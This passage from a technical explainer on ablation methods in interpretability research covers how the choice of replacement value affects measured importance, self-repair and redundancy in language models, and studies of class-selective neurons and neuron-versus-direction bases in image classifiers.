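where L measures how far apart two predictions are. The average at a* is the loss gap of the feature.

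No replacement that ignores the current input can have a smaller loss gap than a*. This is true of zero, the mean and any other constant because a* is defined as the constant with the smallest gap. Resample ablation inserts a random value, and its loss gap is a weighted average of the gaps for the values it might insert. That average can't be lower than the smallest of those gaps, which is at least as large as the gap for a*.

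We can check this with y = 3a, where a is 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the other half, and L is the squared difference. Zero ablation changes the logit by 0 or 30, so its loss gap is (0 + 900)/2 = 450. Resampling inserts the wrong value half the time, which also gives 450. Mean ablation inserts 5, which always changes the logit by 15 and gives a gap of 225. The mean is the optimal constant here because the example is linear and L is the squared difference. In a real network there is no formula for the optimal constant a*, so Li and Janson start at the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

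Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to supply the recipient's name. For the median component, the loss gap under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the gap under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. None of the replacements contains any information about the current sentence, so they attribute the whole excess over optimal ablation to spoofing, which would account for nearly nine-tenths of the median component's apparent importance under zero ablation.

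The choice of replacement also changed how the components ranked. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with a reference ranking, which they got by replacing each component's value with the one it takes on the same sentence with different names. This removes the relevant information and leaves most of the rest intact. The rank correlation with the reference was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

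Optimal ablation doesn't remove all spoofing, because there may be no value that is neutral for the later layers. Li and Janson also concede that the best constant might activate mechanisms that the network doesn't normally use for the task. Their proof is about the loss gap, which counts any change in the predictions, so it doesn't guarantee the smallest drop in the logit of one class. Someone who wants to measure how much a feature adds to that logit still has a reason to set the feature to zero, since optimal ablation, like mean ablation, doesn't count a constant contribution.

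### Do conclusions survive a change of replacement?

Large differences in measured importance need not overturn a study's conclusions. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* on five language models and six tasks. They first used zero ablation to remove circuits, the sets of components that matter for a particular task, and measured how far accuracy fell. They then repeated the main experiments with mean ablation, averaging over altered versions of each task's prompts.

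The accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of whole attention heads and blocks of neurons. For circuits of individual neurons, it was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the researchers selected the neurons. They also calculated how much more accuracy the model lost from removing a circuit than from removing a random set of the same size, as a share of its original accuracy. Switching methods left this share at 0.49 for neurons selected one way and lowered it from 0.50 to 0.45 for neurons selected the other way. The largest differences were in two Llama models, where it fell from 0.48 to 0.39 and from 0.49 to 0.36. The study's conclusions held throughout.

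This doesn't contradict Li and Janson's result. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set that they removed in the same way, so any disruption common to both would cancel out. When comparing neurons with directions, the disruption would cancel out only if the replacement disrupts the network equally for both.

There is less evidence for image classifiers. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, mostly used zero ablation on small classifiers of digits, clothing and objects. In a few cases, they found that mean ablation hurt performance slightly less than zero ablation.

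### When another feature does the same job

Even with a perfect replacement value, removing features one at a time can miss important ones. We saw this with the function in which either of two features is enough, which we can also write as

y = min(1, a₁ + a₂)

At a₁ = a₂ = 1, the two single drops add up to 0, but the joint drop is 1.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found this pattern in a small network that recognises handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. They removed neurons singly and in pairs from its first hidden layer, which has only 20. Removing a pair often did more damage than the two single removals combined. For one pair, the network still recognised more than half of the sixes after losing either neuron but misclassified them after losing both. Removing a different pair raised the accuracy on fives by 5.16 percentage points,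 more than the combined gains from removing each neuron alone (3.14 and 0.45).

Meyes and colleagues take the extra damage as a sign of redundancy, but they measured accuracy, and accuracy can show the same pattern without any redundancy. Suppose the correct class leads by 5 logits, and each of two neurons contributes 3 to that lead. Removing one leaves a lead of 2, so the answer stays correct. Removing both puts the class behind by 1, so the answer is wrong. The accuracy drops are 0, 0 and 1, but the lead drops by 3, 3 and 6 logits, so the two neurons' effects add up exactly. Measuring logits instead would avoid this ambiguity.

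The joint effect can also be smaller than the sum. When both features are needed, as in y = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1), removing either one lowers y by 1, and removing both still lowers it by only 1. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) gives an example from a network trained on biological cells. For each of 20 pairs of features from the same biological pathway, removing both features had less effect than the sum of the two single removals, with a median ratio of 0.74. We therefore can't correct for interactions by assuming that single drops are always too low.

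### Self-repair in language models

A spare copy is already active before the removal, but in language models the later layers can also change what they do afterward. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named player plays. Because every layer adds its output to a running total, they could compare a layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the most likely next word. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced and all the later layers run again.

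In most layers, the total effect of a removal was smaller than its direct effect, even though the removal also deprives later layers of information. When one attention layer was removed, a later attention layer contributed more than before, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the monster that regrows its heads. Some of the last blocks of neurons normally lower the logit of the most likely word, and after the removal they lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

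Rushing and Nanda extended the experiment to single attention heads, ordinary text and several families of models. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in many heads in the later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the original contribution, so the model did better without the head. They estimate that the LayerNorm rescaling alone makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect.

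Some of this "repair" doesn't require a backup component. Suppose one component adds 10 to a logit, and a later component that depends on it subtracts 7. If we remove the first, the second stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 10. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this opposition already exists in the intact model, and that earlier studies mostly looked for it only after removing a component.

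This kind of compensation can run out. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on the language model Pythia-410M that removed ten attention heads with a similar function one after another. Other heads had been suppressing the same output, and each removal weakened their suppression. By the tenth removal, the suppression was almost gone, so weakening it further could do little to compensate.

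### What a small drop can and can't show

A small drop shows that the network can produce nearly the same logit without the feature, as long as everything else stays in place. The feature may still contribute a lot in the intact network if a second feature does the same job or later layers compensate for the removal. McGrath and colleagues suggest that networks are more likely to withstand the removal of more important components.

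Neither problem affects logits at the last layer of an image classifier such as ResNet50, where each neuron's contribution is fixed. Unnatural activation vectors are also harmless there because the weights are the same for every vector. The replacement value still matters, as the example with the two St Bernard features showed.

At earlier layers, ranking components by the drop from removing each one alone may still be useful. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components are usually far more important than the rest, so they stay at the top even if self-repair hides much of their effect. But a researcher may wrongly include or leave out components near the threshold.

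Backup components are easy to miss when components are removed one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined GPT-2-small, where earlier research had identified three heads that supply the name in the gift-giving sentences and eight backups for them. It ranked all the heads except the main three and measured how often a backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone put the backup higher 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the main three were removed raised this to 94%.

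### Removing groups and sharing the credit

Removing two features together reveals when one backs up the other, which single removals miss, but there are many groups to test. The 2,048 neurons in the last layer of ResNet50 form about 2.1 million pairs. Removing single neurons often had a negligible effect in the networks Amjad and colleagues studied, so they ranked neurons by a property, such as how much information each carries about the class, and removed more and more of them in that order. This method tests whether the property is related to importance, but it doesn't give each neuron its own score.

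The replacement value also matters when removing groups of features. In the min(1, a₁ + a₂) example, suppose both features are 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest. Replacing each with its mean of 0.5 still gives an output of 1, so even removing both features together doesn't lower the output on the inputs where they were 1.

The Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over all sets of the other features, takes every group into account. To calculate it, start with every feature removed and restore them one at a time in some order. When it is feature i's turn, record how much the output rises. The Shapley value is the average of this rise over all possible orders:

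φᵢ = average over orders of [s(earlier features and i) − s(earlier features)]

For y = min(1, a₁ + a₂), the two features can be added in either order. The first raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each feature averages 0.5 over the two orders, which is its Shapley value. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the full output and the output with everything removed. If ten neurons carry the same signal and any one of them is enough, each gets 0.1, whereas occluding them one at a time gives each a score of 0.

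Researchers who use Shapley values still have to choose what to put in a removed feature's place, since Li and Janson note that Shapley values work with any kind of ablation. Using Shapley values may even make disruption worse, because on average half of the other features are already missing when a feature is removed.

When both features are needed, the Shapley values are again 0.5 and 0.5, because the output rises only when the second feature is restored. Like integrated gradients, Shapley values can't distinguish a feature that has a backup from one the network needs, but removing one feature at a time can.

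## How much does a network depend on single neurons?

In 2018, one group of researchers removed neurons that respond mainly to one class and found them no more important than other neurons. Another group soon replied that removing a single neuron could badly damage a network's recognition of bedrooms or waterfalls. Both results hold, because removing a neuron can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing the average over all classes.

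### Networks that memorise

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) begins with networks that memorise random labels. Nothing in a picture predicts a random label, so the network has to store each case separately. This should take up more of its capacity, making a randomly chosen neuron more likely to be one the network needs.

They tested this on a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. Before training, they shuffled some or all of the labels. After training, they removed more and more neurons in random order, setting each to zero, and recorded the accuracy on the training images at each step. In the two larger networks, they removed neurons only from the last three layers. Networks that had learned shuffled labels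 lost accuracy after fewer removals than networks that had learned the true ones.

The pattern also appeared without any shuffling. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on the true CIFAR-10 labels, and the five that did best on new images withstood removal better than the five that did worst. Across another 192 networks trained with various settings, robustness to removal had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images.

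Training methods also affected robustness. Dropout protected a network only up to the fraction of neurons it had switched off during training. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's activations, made networks more robust throughout.

Neurons were set to zero because setting them to their average did more damage in the CIFAR-10 network. Amjad and colleagues saw the reverse in a few cases.

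Despite the paper's title, the directions that Morcos and colleagues removed were all single neurons. To disturb other directions, they added random noise to all the neurons at once, and the performance of the memorising networks again dropped more. These experiments compare different networks, not neurons and directions inside the same network.

### Are class-selective neurons more important?

The finding that started the dispute concerned class selectivity, which measures how strongly a neuron favours one class:

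selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation on all the others. A neuron that averages 6 on St Bernards and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A neuron that responds only to St Bernards scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0.

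Morcos and colleagues removed neurons one at a time and measured how much the loss on new images rose. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective neurons were no more important than others. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a blog post by Morcos and Barrett (2018), found that "cat neurons" are easier to interpret than confusing neurons but no more important.

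Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, similarly found that in two networks, deleting a selective neuron slightly improved performance, while deleting non-selective ones reduced it. Networks with both kinds performed best, so Kanda and colleagues didn't conclude that selective neurons are useless.

Amjad and colleagues suggested that part of the problem was pooling neurons from different layers. Selectivity usually rises with depth, while removing neurons does more damage in early layers. Suppose two early neurons have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them causes drops of 5 and 6 points. Two late neurons have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them causes drops of 1 and 2 points. In each layer the more selective neuron matters more, but across all four neurons selectivity and damage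 are negatively correlated, which is an example of Simpson's paradox.

In Amjad and colleagues' own small networks, selectivity was a poor guide to importance across layers but a useful one within a layer, at least with ReLUs. This can't fully explain the earlier result, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately and found no positive relationship. But the procedures differed, as Amjad and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively from fully connected networks, which makes backup neurons less of a problem.

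A low selectivity score also doesn't mean that a neuron is hard to interpret. A neuron that detects snow would respond to images of ski resorts, glaciers and huskies, so it would score lower than a neuron that responds to one class, even though it's easy to interpret. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't measured selectivity for features like this. But they repeated the analysis with mutual information, which counts what a neuron reveals about several classes, and got similar results.

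### Damage to one class

Average accuracy can also hide large effects on individual classes. Suppose a network classifies 50,000 test images, 50 from each of 1,000 classes, and gets 76% of them right. Removing one neuron makes it misclassify all 40 of the guacamole images it used to get right. Accuracy on guacamole falls from 80% to 0, but overall accuracy falls only from 76% to 75.92%. Overall accuracy would fall by the same amount if removing a neuron made the network misclassify one more image in each of 40 classes, but then no class would lose more than 2 percentage points.

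*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) therefore measured the accuracy drop in every class and recorded the largest, called the max class accuracy drop. In the example, it is 80 points for the guacamole neuron and 2 for the other.

They removed neurons from AlexNet and ResNet18, each trained once on ImageNet and once on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One neuron in the last convolutional layer of the Places version of AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the neurons in this layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, although no removal lowered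 overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

Removing several neurons did more damage. Zhou and colleagues removed neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one whose loss most reduced accuracy on a given class. Averaged over classes, accuracy on the chosen class fell by about 28 percentage points after five removals and more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference.

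They confirmed that a neuron's selectivity is a poor guide to the drop in overall accuracy. But more selective neurons tended to have larger max class accuracy drops. A simple classifier could also use a neuron's selectivity for each class to predict which class would lose the most accuracy. It was right 38% of the time on networks it was not trained on, whereas random guessing among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time.

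The largest drop among many classes can be sizeable by chance alone. Suppose a removal causes errors on 500 of the 50,000 test images, scattered at random. That averages one error for every two classes, but the worst-hit class would probably lose about four images, a drop of 8 points. Drops of 23 or 50 points are too large to explain this way, but many of the drops just over 10 points could be partly luck.

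Zhou and colleagues' comparison of neurons with random directions deals with this problem. They rotated a layer's activations into a random new basis, as in *Network Dissection*, then set one coordinate to zero and rotated back, which removes a random direction instead of a neuron. Chance inflates the largest accuracy drop over all classes in both cases, but that drop was clearly larger for neurons. Removing a neuron also reduced overall accuracy more, though the difference was very small.

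Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023) report a more extreme case in *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models*. They used a language model and an image-text model to describe neurons automatically, then removed some neurons from the last convolutional layer. Removing the one described as "a dip or spread made from mashed avocado" reduced accuracy on "guacamole" by 84%. They picked this neuron as an illustration, so such a large drop may not be typical.

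### How many neurons does a class need?

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) extended the question from single neurons to small groups. They used a VGG16 trained on Places, whose last convolutional layer has 512 neurons. For each class, they measured how accurately the network could tell it from all the others, on a test where guessing gives 50%. They ranked the neurons by how much removing each one reduced this accuracy on training images. They then removed the top-ranked neurons and measured accuracy on separate images, so that neurons ranked highly by chance could not inflate the result.

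The four most important neurons for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Here is what happened when they removed different sets:

| Neurons removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

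The results were similar for the other classes. Removing a class's 20 most important neurons reduced average accuracy to 53.0%, close to guessing. Removing the other 492 neurons instead reduced average accuracy by only 3.6 points.

Twenty of 512 neurons is a small share, but it is still many more than one neuron per class. The network seems to recognise a ski resort by combining detectors for its parts, much as the code with separate neurons for colour and shape represents a red square. Bau and colleagues also found that the neurons that best matched a recognisable concept were important to many classes. This weakens the case against readable neurons, because a test of class selectivity would give such neurons low scores.

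In a very small network, even overall accuracy can depend on one neuron. Meyes and colleagues removed one of the 20 neurons in the first layer of their digit network, which lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points and accuracy on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 by more than 80 points. Removing another neuron in the same layer lowered overall accuracy by only 1.4 points. The small effects on overall accuracy in larger networks may therefore be partly due to the networks' size.

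### Training networks without selective neurons

Removing a neuron tests a network that learned to work with that neuron in place. It can't tell us whether the network had to learn selective neurons at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing the training objective:

loss = usual classification loss − α × average class selectivity

Training minimizes the loss, so a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalizes it. They trained 20 copies of a network at each setting and left the output layer out of the average, since it has to be selective. These are their results with a penalty on selectivity:

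| Network and images | Reduction in selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 2.5 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of about 20 | about −2 points |
| A network like VGG16, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 5 | −0.5 points |
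| A network like VGG16, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 10 | about −1 point |

Rewarding class selectivity in single neurons lowered accuracy. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward tested had this effect, and a strong one brought accuracy down to about 25%. The researchers concluded that such selectivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

The penalty could cause a network to move its selectivity from single neurons to directions instead of losing it. For example, if a St Bernard direction were spread evenly over many neurons, none of them might look selective. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by finding the combinations of neurons with the highest class selectivity. Even these became less selective as the penalty increased, so the network had not simply moved its selectivity from neurons to directions.

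The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the selectivity of the best combinations hardly changed. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the penalty may have less effect so close to the output. It is also possible that class information in these layers moved from single neurons into distributed directions.

In announcing the work, Meta AI (2020) compared selective neurons to a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but doesn't propel it. The experiments don't quite establish this. They show that a network can learn to work without selective neurons, but a network that learned with them may still use them. For example, AlexNet certainly used its bed neuron to recognize bedrooms.

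In their position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued more generally that easily interpreted neurons can mislead researchers. A striking picture of what activates a neuron encourages people to assume that the picture is typical of what the neuron responds to, that the neuron handles a separate part of the task, and that the neuron is typical of the network. The first assumption can fail even in a simple example, which they take from Ferenc Huszár. If a neuron responds to random noise, an algorithm may compute a plain grey square as the neuron's ideal input, which looks nothing like the noise that normally activates it.

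The second assumption can also fail, but Zhou and colleagues' results support a weaker version of it, in which many neurons matter mainly to a few classes. The third is harder to defend, because a researcher who looks only at the most readable neurons learns little about the rest.

### Selective neurons early in training

If networks can do without selective neurons, it is puzzling that they learn them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, 2023) tracked selectivity in ResNet50 as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data. Over the next few passes it fell again in the early and middle layers, but it stayed high in the last of the network's four groups of layers.

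The effect of removing selective neurons changed in a similar way during training. In the early and middle layers, removing them reduced accuracy more at the start of training than later, but removing random neurons always reduced it more. In the last group of layers, removing selective neurons reduced accuracy more than removing random ones throughout training. This fits the results of Zhou, Zhao and Bau and their colleagues, whose most striking examples come from the last convolutional layers.

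Penalizing selectivity from the start of training made ResNet50 significantly less accurate, but penalizing it from the fifth pass onward made little difference. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons in the early and middle layers of a trained network are largely left over from a stage of training when they were useful. The result also limits the earlier claim that selectivity is unnecessary, which was based on smaller networks and image datasets.

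### Contributions and newer models

Many of these studies chose neurons by their activations. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) instead measures each neuron's contribution to the output of ResNet50. It applies integrated gradients to the highest logit for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, then sums each channel's contributions over all positions in the image.

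At every layer examined, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations were, and the concentration increased with depth. Many active channels therefore contribute little to a given decision. A strongly active channel can also lower the logit, which you can't tell from its activation alone. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have large negative ones at others, but this link was weaker in later layers.

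Melander and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions to find groups of channels that act together, which they call modes. The modes tracked ImageNet classes more closely than single channels did, even though the autoencoder was trained without class labels. They removed 2% of the channels, chosen using the two modes most correlated with "black widow". Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while other classes were largely unaffected. Groups chosen from contributions worked better for this than groups chosen from activations.

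This is evidence that channels work in groups, but it doesn't show that a network relies more on directions than on neurons. Melander and colleagues used the modes to choose channels, then removed each chosen channel entirely, including anything else it represented. The modes' advantage over single channels was in how well they tracked the classes, not in how much removing them changed the output.

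In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, the same removals were less effective. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, removed the 50 most important neurons for each ImageNet class from early, middle and late layers of the transformer DeiT-III, replacing them with their averages. In the late layers, a few classes had unusually large logit drops, so some predictions depended strongly on those 50 neurons. The neurons still responded to many classes, and removing most of the network's weights and retraining it did not consistently make them more selective.

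Models that describe images can withstand the loss of far more neurons. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core (2025)* reports that the part of InstructBLIP that processes the image fails only after 8% to 26% of its neurons are removed. For images of dogs, 20,000 of its 239,616 neurons had to be removed to lower the match between image and description by 31%. The component that passes visual information to the language model was much more sensitive, and removing 70 of its 9,216 neurons had about the same effect.

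Studies differ in what they call a "neuron". In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) use the word for the weight of a single connection. They found that at most about 25% of the largest tenth of weights were also among the tenth whose removal affected accuracy most. Zhou and colleagues had found that the total size of a neuron's incoming weights is a good guide to its importance. The results don't conflict, because Zhou and colleagues looked at whole neurons, which combine many connections.

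### Why removing neurons can't settle the question

In the larger classifiers, removing any one neuron rarely reduces overall accuracy much, but it sometimes causes a large drop in accuracy on a particular class. The small overall drops are not reliable evidence for distributed representations, nor are the large class drops reliable evidence for local ones.

A small drop after removing a neuron may only mean that another neuron carries the same signal. A large drop is also ambiguous, because the neuron may represent the feature only together with others. For the dog on the lawn, removing neuron 2 lowers the St Bernard logit from 10 to 4. If a rival class has a logit of 5 both before and after the removal, the network now misclassifies the picture. Neuron 2 then looks like a dedicated St Bernard neuron, even though both neurons together represent the dog's face.

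To compare single neurons with distributed representations, researchers have to remove directions as well as neurons. Leavitt and Morcos described such a test in their position paper. It would remove a direction that combines several neurons and responds to one feature, such as curves, and measure how much accuracy falls on round objects. If accuracy falls more than it does when single neurons that respond to curves are removed, the network relies more on the distributed representation. Zhou and colleagues had already compared neurons with random directions, but a direction that responds to a particular feature could matter much more than a random one.

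## Do image classifiers rely more on distributed features than on neurons?

In November 2024, *Local vs distributed representations* reported that ResNet50 relies significantly more on learned directions than on single neurons. But the revised version, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), found no significant difference in ResNet50 and a small advantage for directions in VGG16.

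The two versions use the same neurons in ResNet50 and choose the directions in the same way, but they differ in how they measure importance and which statistical test they use.

### Pairing each neuron with a direction

Colin and colleagues started from 80 neurons that Zimmermann and others had used in a 2023 study of ResNet50. The neurons lie in 43 layers, which belong to four groups called layer1 to layer4. For each neuron, they found a matching direction in five steps:

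1. Find the 300 images in the ImageNet validation set that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. Record the activations of the neuron's whole layer on these images.
3. Use NMF to find ten directions whose weighted sums come close to these activations.
4. Note which of the ten has the largest weight on each image.
5. Choose the direction that has the largest weight on the most images.

The third step uses Concept Recursive Activation Factorization (CRAFT), a dictionary learning method that Fel, Picard and others published in 2023. This step learns a separate small dictionary for each neuron from the images that activate it, whereas a sparse autoencoder usually learns one large dictionary for a layer from a wide range of images.

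Suppose a neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, like the one in Inception v1, and 180 of its 300 images show cars while 120 show cats. If NMF finds one direction for car fronts and another for cat faces, the car direction will have the largest weight on about 180 images and become the neuron's partner. The study then compares a neuron that responds to two patterns with a direction for only one of them.

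Colin and colleagues explain in an appendix why they chose directions by frequency. They expected a neuron to encode fewer than ten patterns, so some of the ten directions would describe noise. Choosing a direction at random could pick one of these and unfairly disadvantage directions. Choosing the direction with the largest effect on the predictions would unfairly favor directions, because the neurons were not selected for their importance.

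They therefore considered frequency the least biased option. It is still somewhat biased, because a direction that often has the largest weight also tends to score higher on any measure that grows with the weight.

### Two measures and two results

| | November 2024 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of importance | Average logit drop | Gradient times input |
| Statistical test | Mann-Whitney test on two separate groups | t-test on matched pairs |
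| ResNet50 | Directions more important (z = −5.86, p < .001) | No significant difference (t(77) = 0.93, p = .36) |
| VGG16 | Not included | Small advantage for directions (t(76) = 3.34, p = .001) |

In the 2024 version, Colin and colleagues set each feature to zero and averaged the resulting logit drop over the 300 images that activated the feature most. The drops were larger for directions than for neurons except in layer1, and the gap grew with depth.

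The Mann-Whitney test ranks all the neuron and direction scores together, then checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The minus sign in z = −5.86 only reflects which group comes first in the calculation. With 80 neurons and 80 directions, a z of this size means that a randomly chosen direction would have a larger logit drop than a randomly chosen neuron about 77% of the time. The difference is clear, but the groups still overlap a lot.

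The 2026 version replaces the logit drop with gradient times input and compares each neuron with its own partner. The t-test takes the difference within each pair, averages these differences and divides the average by its standard error:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of pairs)

The number in brackets after t is one less than the number of pairs, so the tests covered 78 pairs in ResNet50 and 77 in VGG16. Dividing t by the square root of the number of pairs gives an average difference of about 0.11 standard deviations in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16.

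The p-value for ResNet50 means that if neurons and directions were equally important on average, a difference at least this large would appear about 36% of the time. The revised analysis therefore no longer supports the claim that ResNet50 relies more on directions, though it doesn't prove that the two are equally important.

### Why the difference may have disappeared

The measure and the test changed together, so we can't tell which removed the effect in ResNet50. Applying both tests to both sets of scores would separate the two explanations, but Colin and colleagues don't report this.

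A small example shows how the measure could be responsible. Take the function from earlier in which either of two neurons is enough,

y = min(1, a₁ + a₂)

and suppose that both activations are 1. The direction (0.71, 0.71) combines the two neurons equally, and the activation vector (1, 1) is 1.41 units of it. The two measures give these scores:

| Feature | Logit drop | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
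| Neuron 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Direction (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0 |

Removing the direction takes away both copies of the signal, so the output falls to 0. Gradient times input gives 0 in all three cases, because a small change in either activation or both leaves the output at 1.

If many neurons in ResNet50 are redundant in this way, directions would have larger logit drops than neurons, but gradient times input might not show the difference. The logit drop is the better measure in this example, because the output does depend on the signal that the two neurons share. The 2026 result is therefore not necessarily more reliable, even though it is newer.

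The logit drop could have exaggerated the 2024 result, because removing a direction changes many neurons at once, which may disrupt the later layers more than removing a single neuron does. Gradient times input avoids this problem because it takes the slope at the original activation.

The 2024 gap was largest in the late layers, which suggests that the choice of measure may not fully explain it. Logit drops and gradient times input must agree at the last layer before the scores, and they should generally be closer when fewer ReLUs remain. We might therefore expect a gap caused only by the choice of measure to be largest in the early layers.

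But this is weak evidence, because most neurons in layer4 still have several ReLUs after them. The gap could also grow simply because all logit drops are larger near the output.

The change of test could also matter, because the Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the scores, while a few very large differences can dominate a t-test.

### How the conclusion changed

In 2024, Colin and colleagues required a superior representation to have features that people find easier to make sense of and that are "demonstrably used by the model". They reported that directions were easier to make sense of than neurons and contributed more to the model's decision, and concluded that "distributed representations constitute a superior basis for interpretability".

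In the abstract of the published version, Colin and colleagues conclude instead that "dictionary-based representations offer a stronger foundation for interpretability". This claim sounds almost as strong, but they now base it on the experiments with people. They call a basis more interpretable if people can recognise its patterns and then identify them in new images. The abstract doesn't mention importance to the model.

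Their advice to other researchers is also narrower. In 2024 they wanted the field to move beyond interpreting local codes, whereas the 2026 paper warns against comparing models only by how interpretable the models' neurons are.

They also replaced the words "local" and "distributed" with "neuron-based" and "dictionary-based", which are more accurate because a direction from a dictionary isn't necessarily spread over many neurons.

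### Features that people can recognise

The evidence favours directions more strongly when features are judged by whether people can recognise them. In the task described earlier, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature and nine that barely activated it. They then decided which of two new images showed the feature, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Experiment in the 2026 version | Correct for directions | Correct for neurons |
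|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet50, with a control for the type of object | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16 | 81.5% | 77.1% |

The control deals with a shortcut that Colin and colleagues noticed in their first experiment. In one trial, the images that barely activated a neuron included monkeys, and one of the two new images also showed a monkey. Participants could rule out that image without knowing what the neuron responded to. A correct answer would reflect their knowledge of animals rather than how recognisable the feature was.

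To make this harder, the researchers searched the 400 images that activated the feature least for some with the same ImageNet labels as the strongly activating ones. If a feature responded to certain pictures of St Bernards, for example, they would look for other pictures of St Bernards that didn't activate it. When there weren't enough, they tried a broader category in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They broadened the category up to three times before giving up on a feature.

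With the control, people did noticeably worse on neurons in layer4, where the shortcut had probably helped most. The overall advantage of directions grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points, but that increase was not statistically significant (p = .13), and Colin and colleagues say the control was only partly successful.

In both ResNet50 experiments, the advantage of directions over neurons was statistically significant and larger for features in deeper layers. An additional experiment in the 2024 version replaced four of the nine images in each set with synthetic pictures designed to show the feature. People scored lower overall than in the controlled experiment with photographs, but they still did better with directions (80.0%) than with neurons (74.1%).

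However, the result depends on how the direction is chosen. In an appendix to the 2024 version, Colin and colleagues also tested people with directions chosen using a larger set of images. For each neuron, they chose the direction that most often had the largest weight on 2,900 images (the 2,500 that activated the neuron most and the 400 that activated it least), rather than on its top 300. They found no significant difference between these directions and neurons.

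They analysed both rules further and kept the original. It may well be the better rule, since many of the 2,900 images have little to do with the neuron's preferred patterns. But the advantage applies to directions selected in a particular way, and another direction from the same dictionary may be no easier to recognise than the neuron.

Colin and colleagues also call the task a loose proxy for interpretability, because people can group images correctly without being able to explain what the images have in common.

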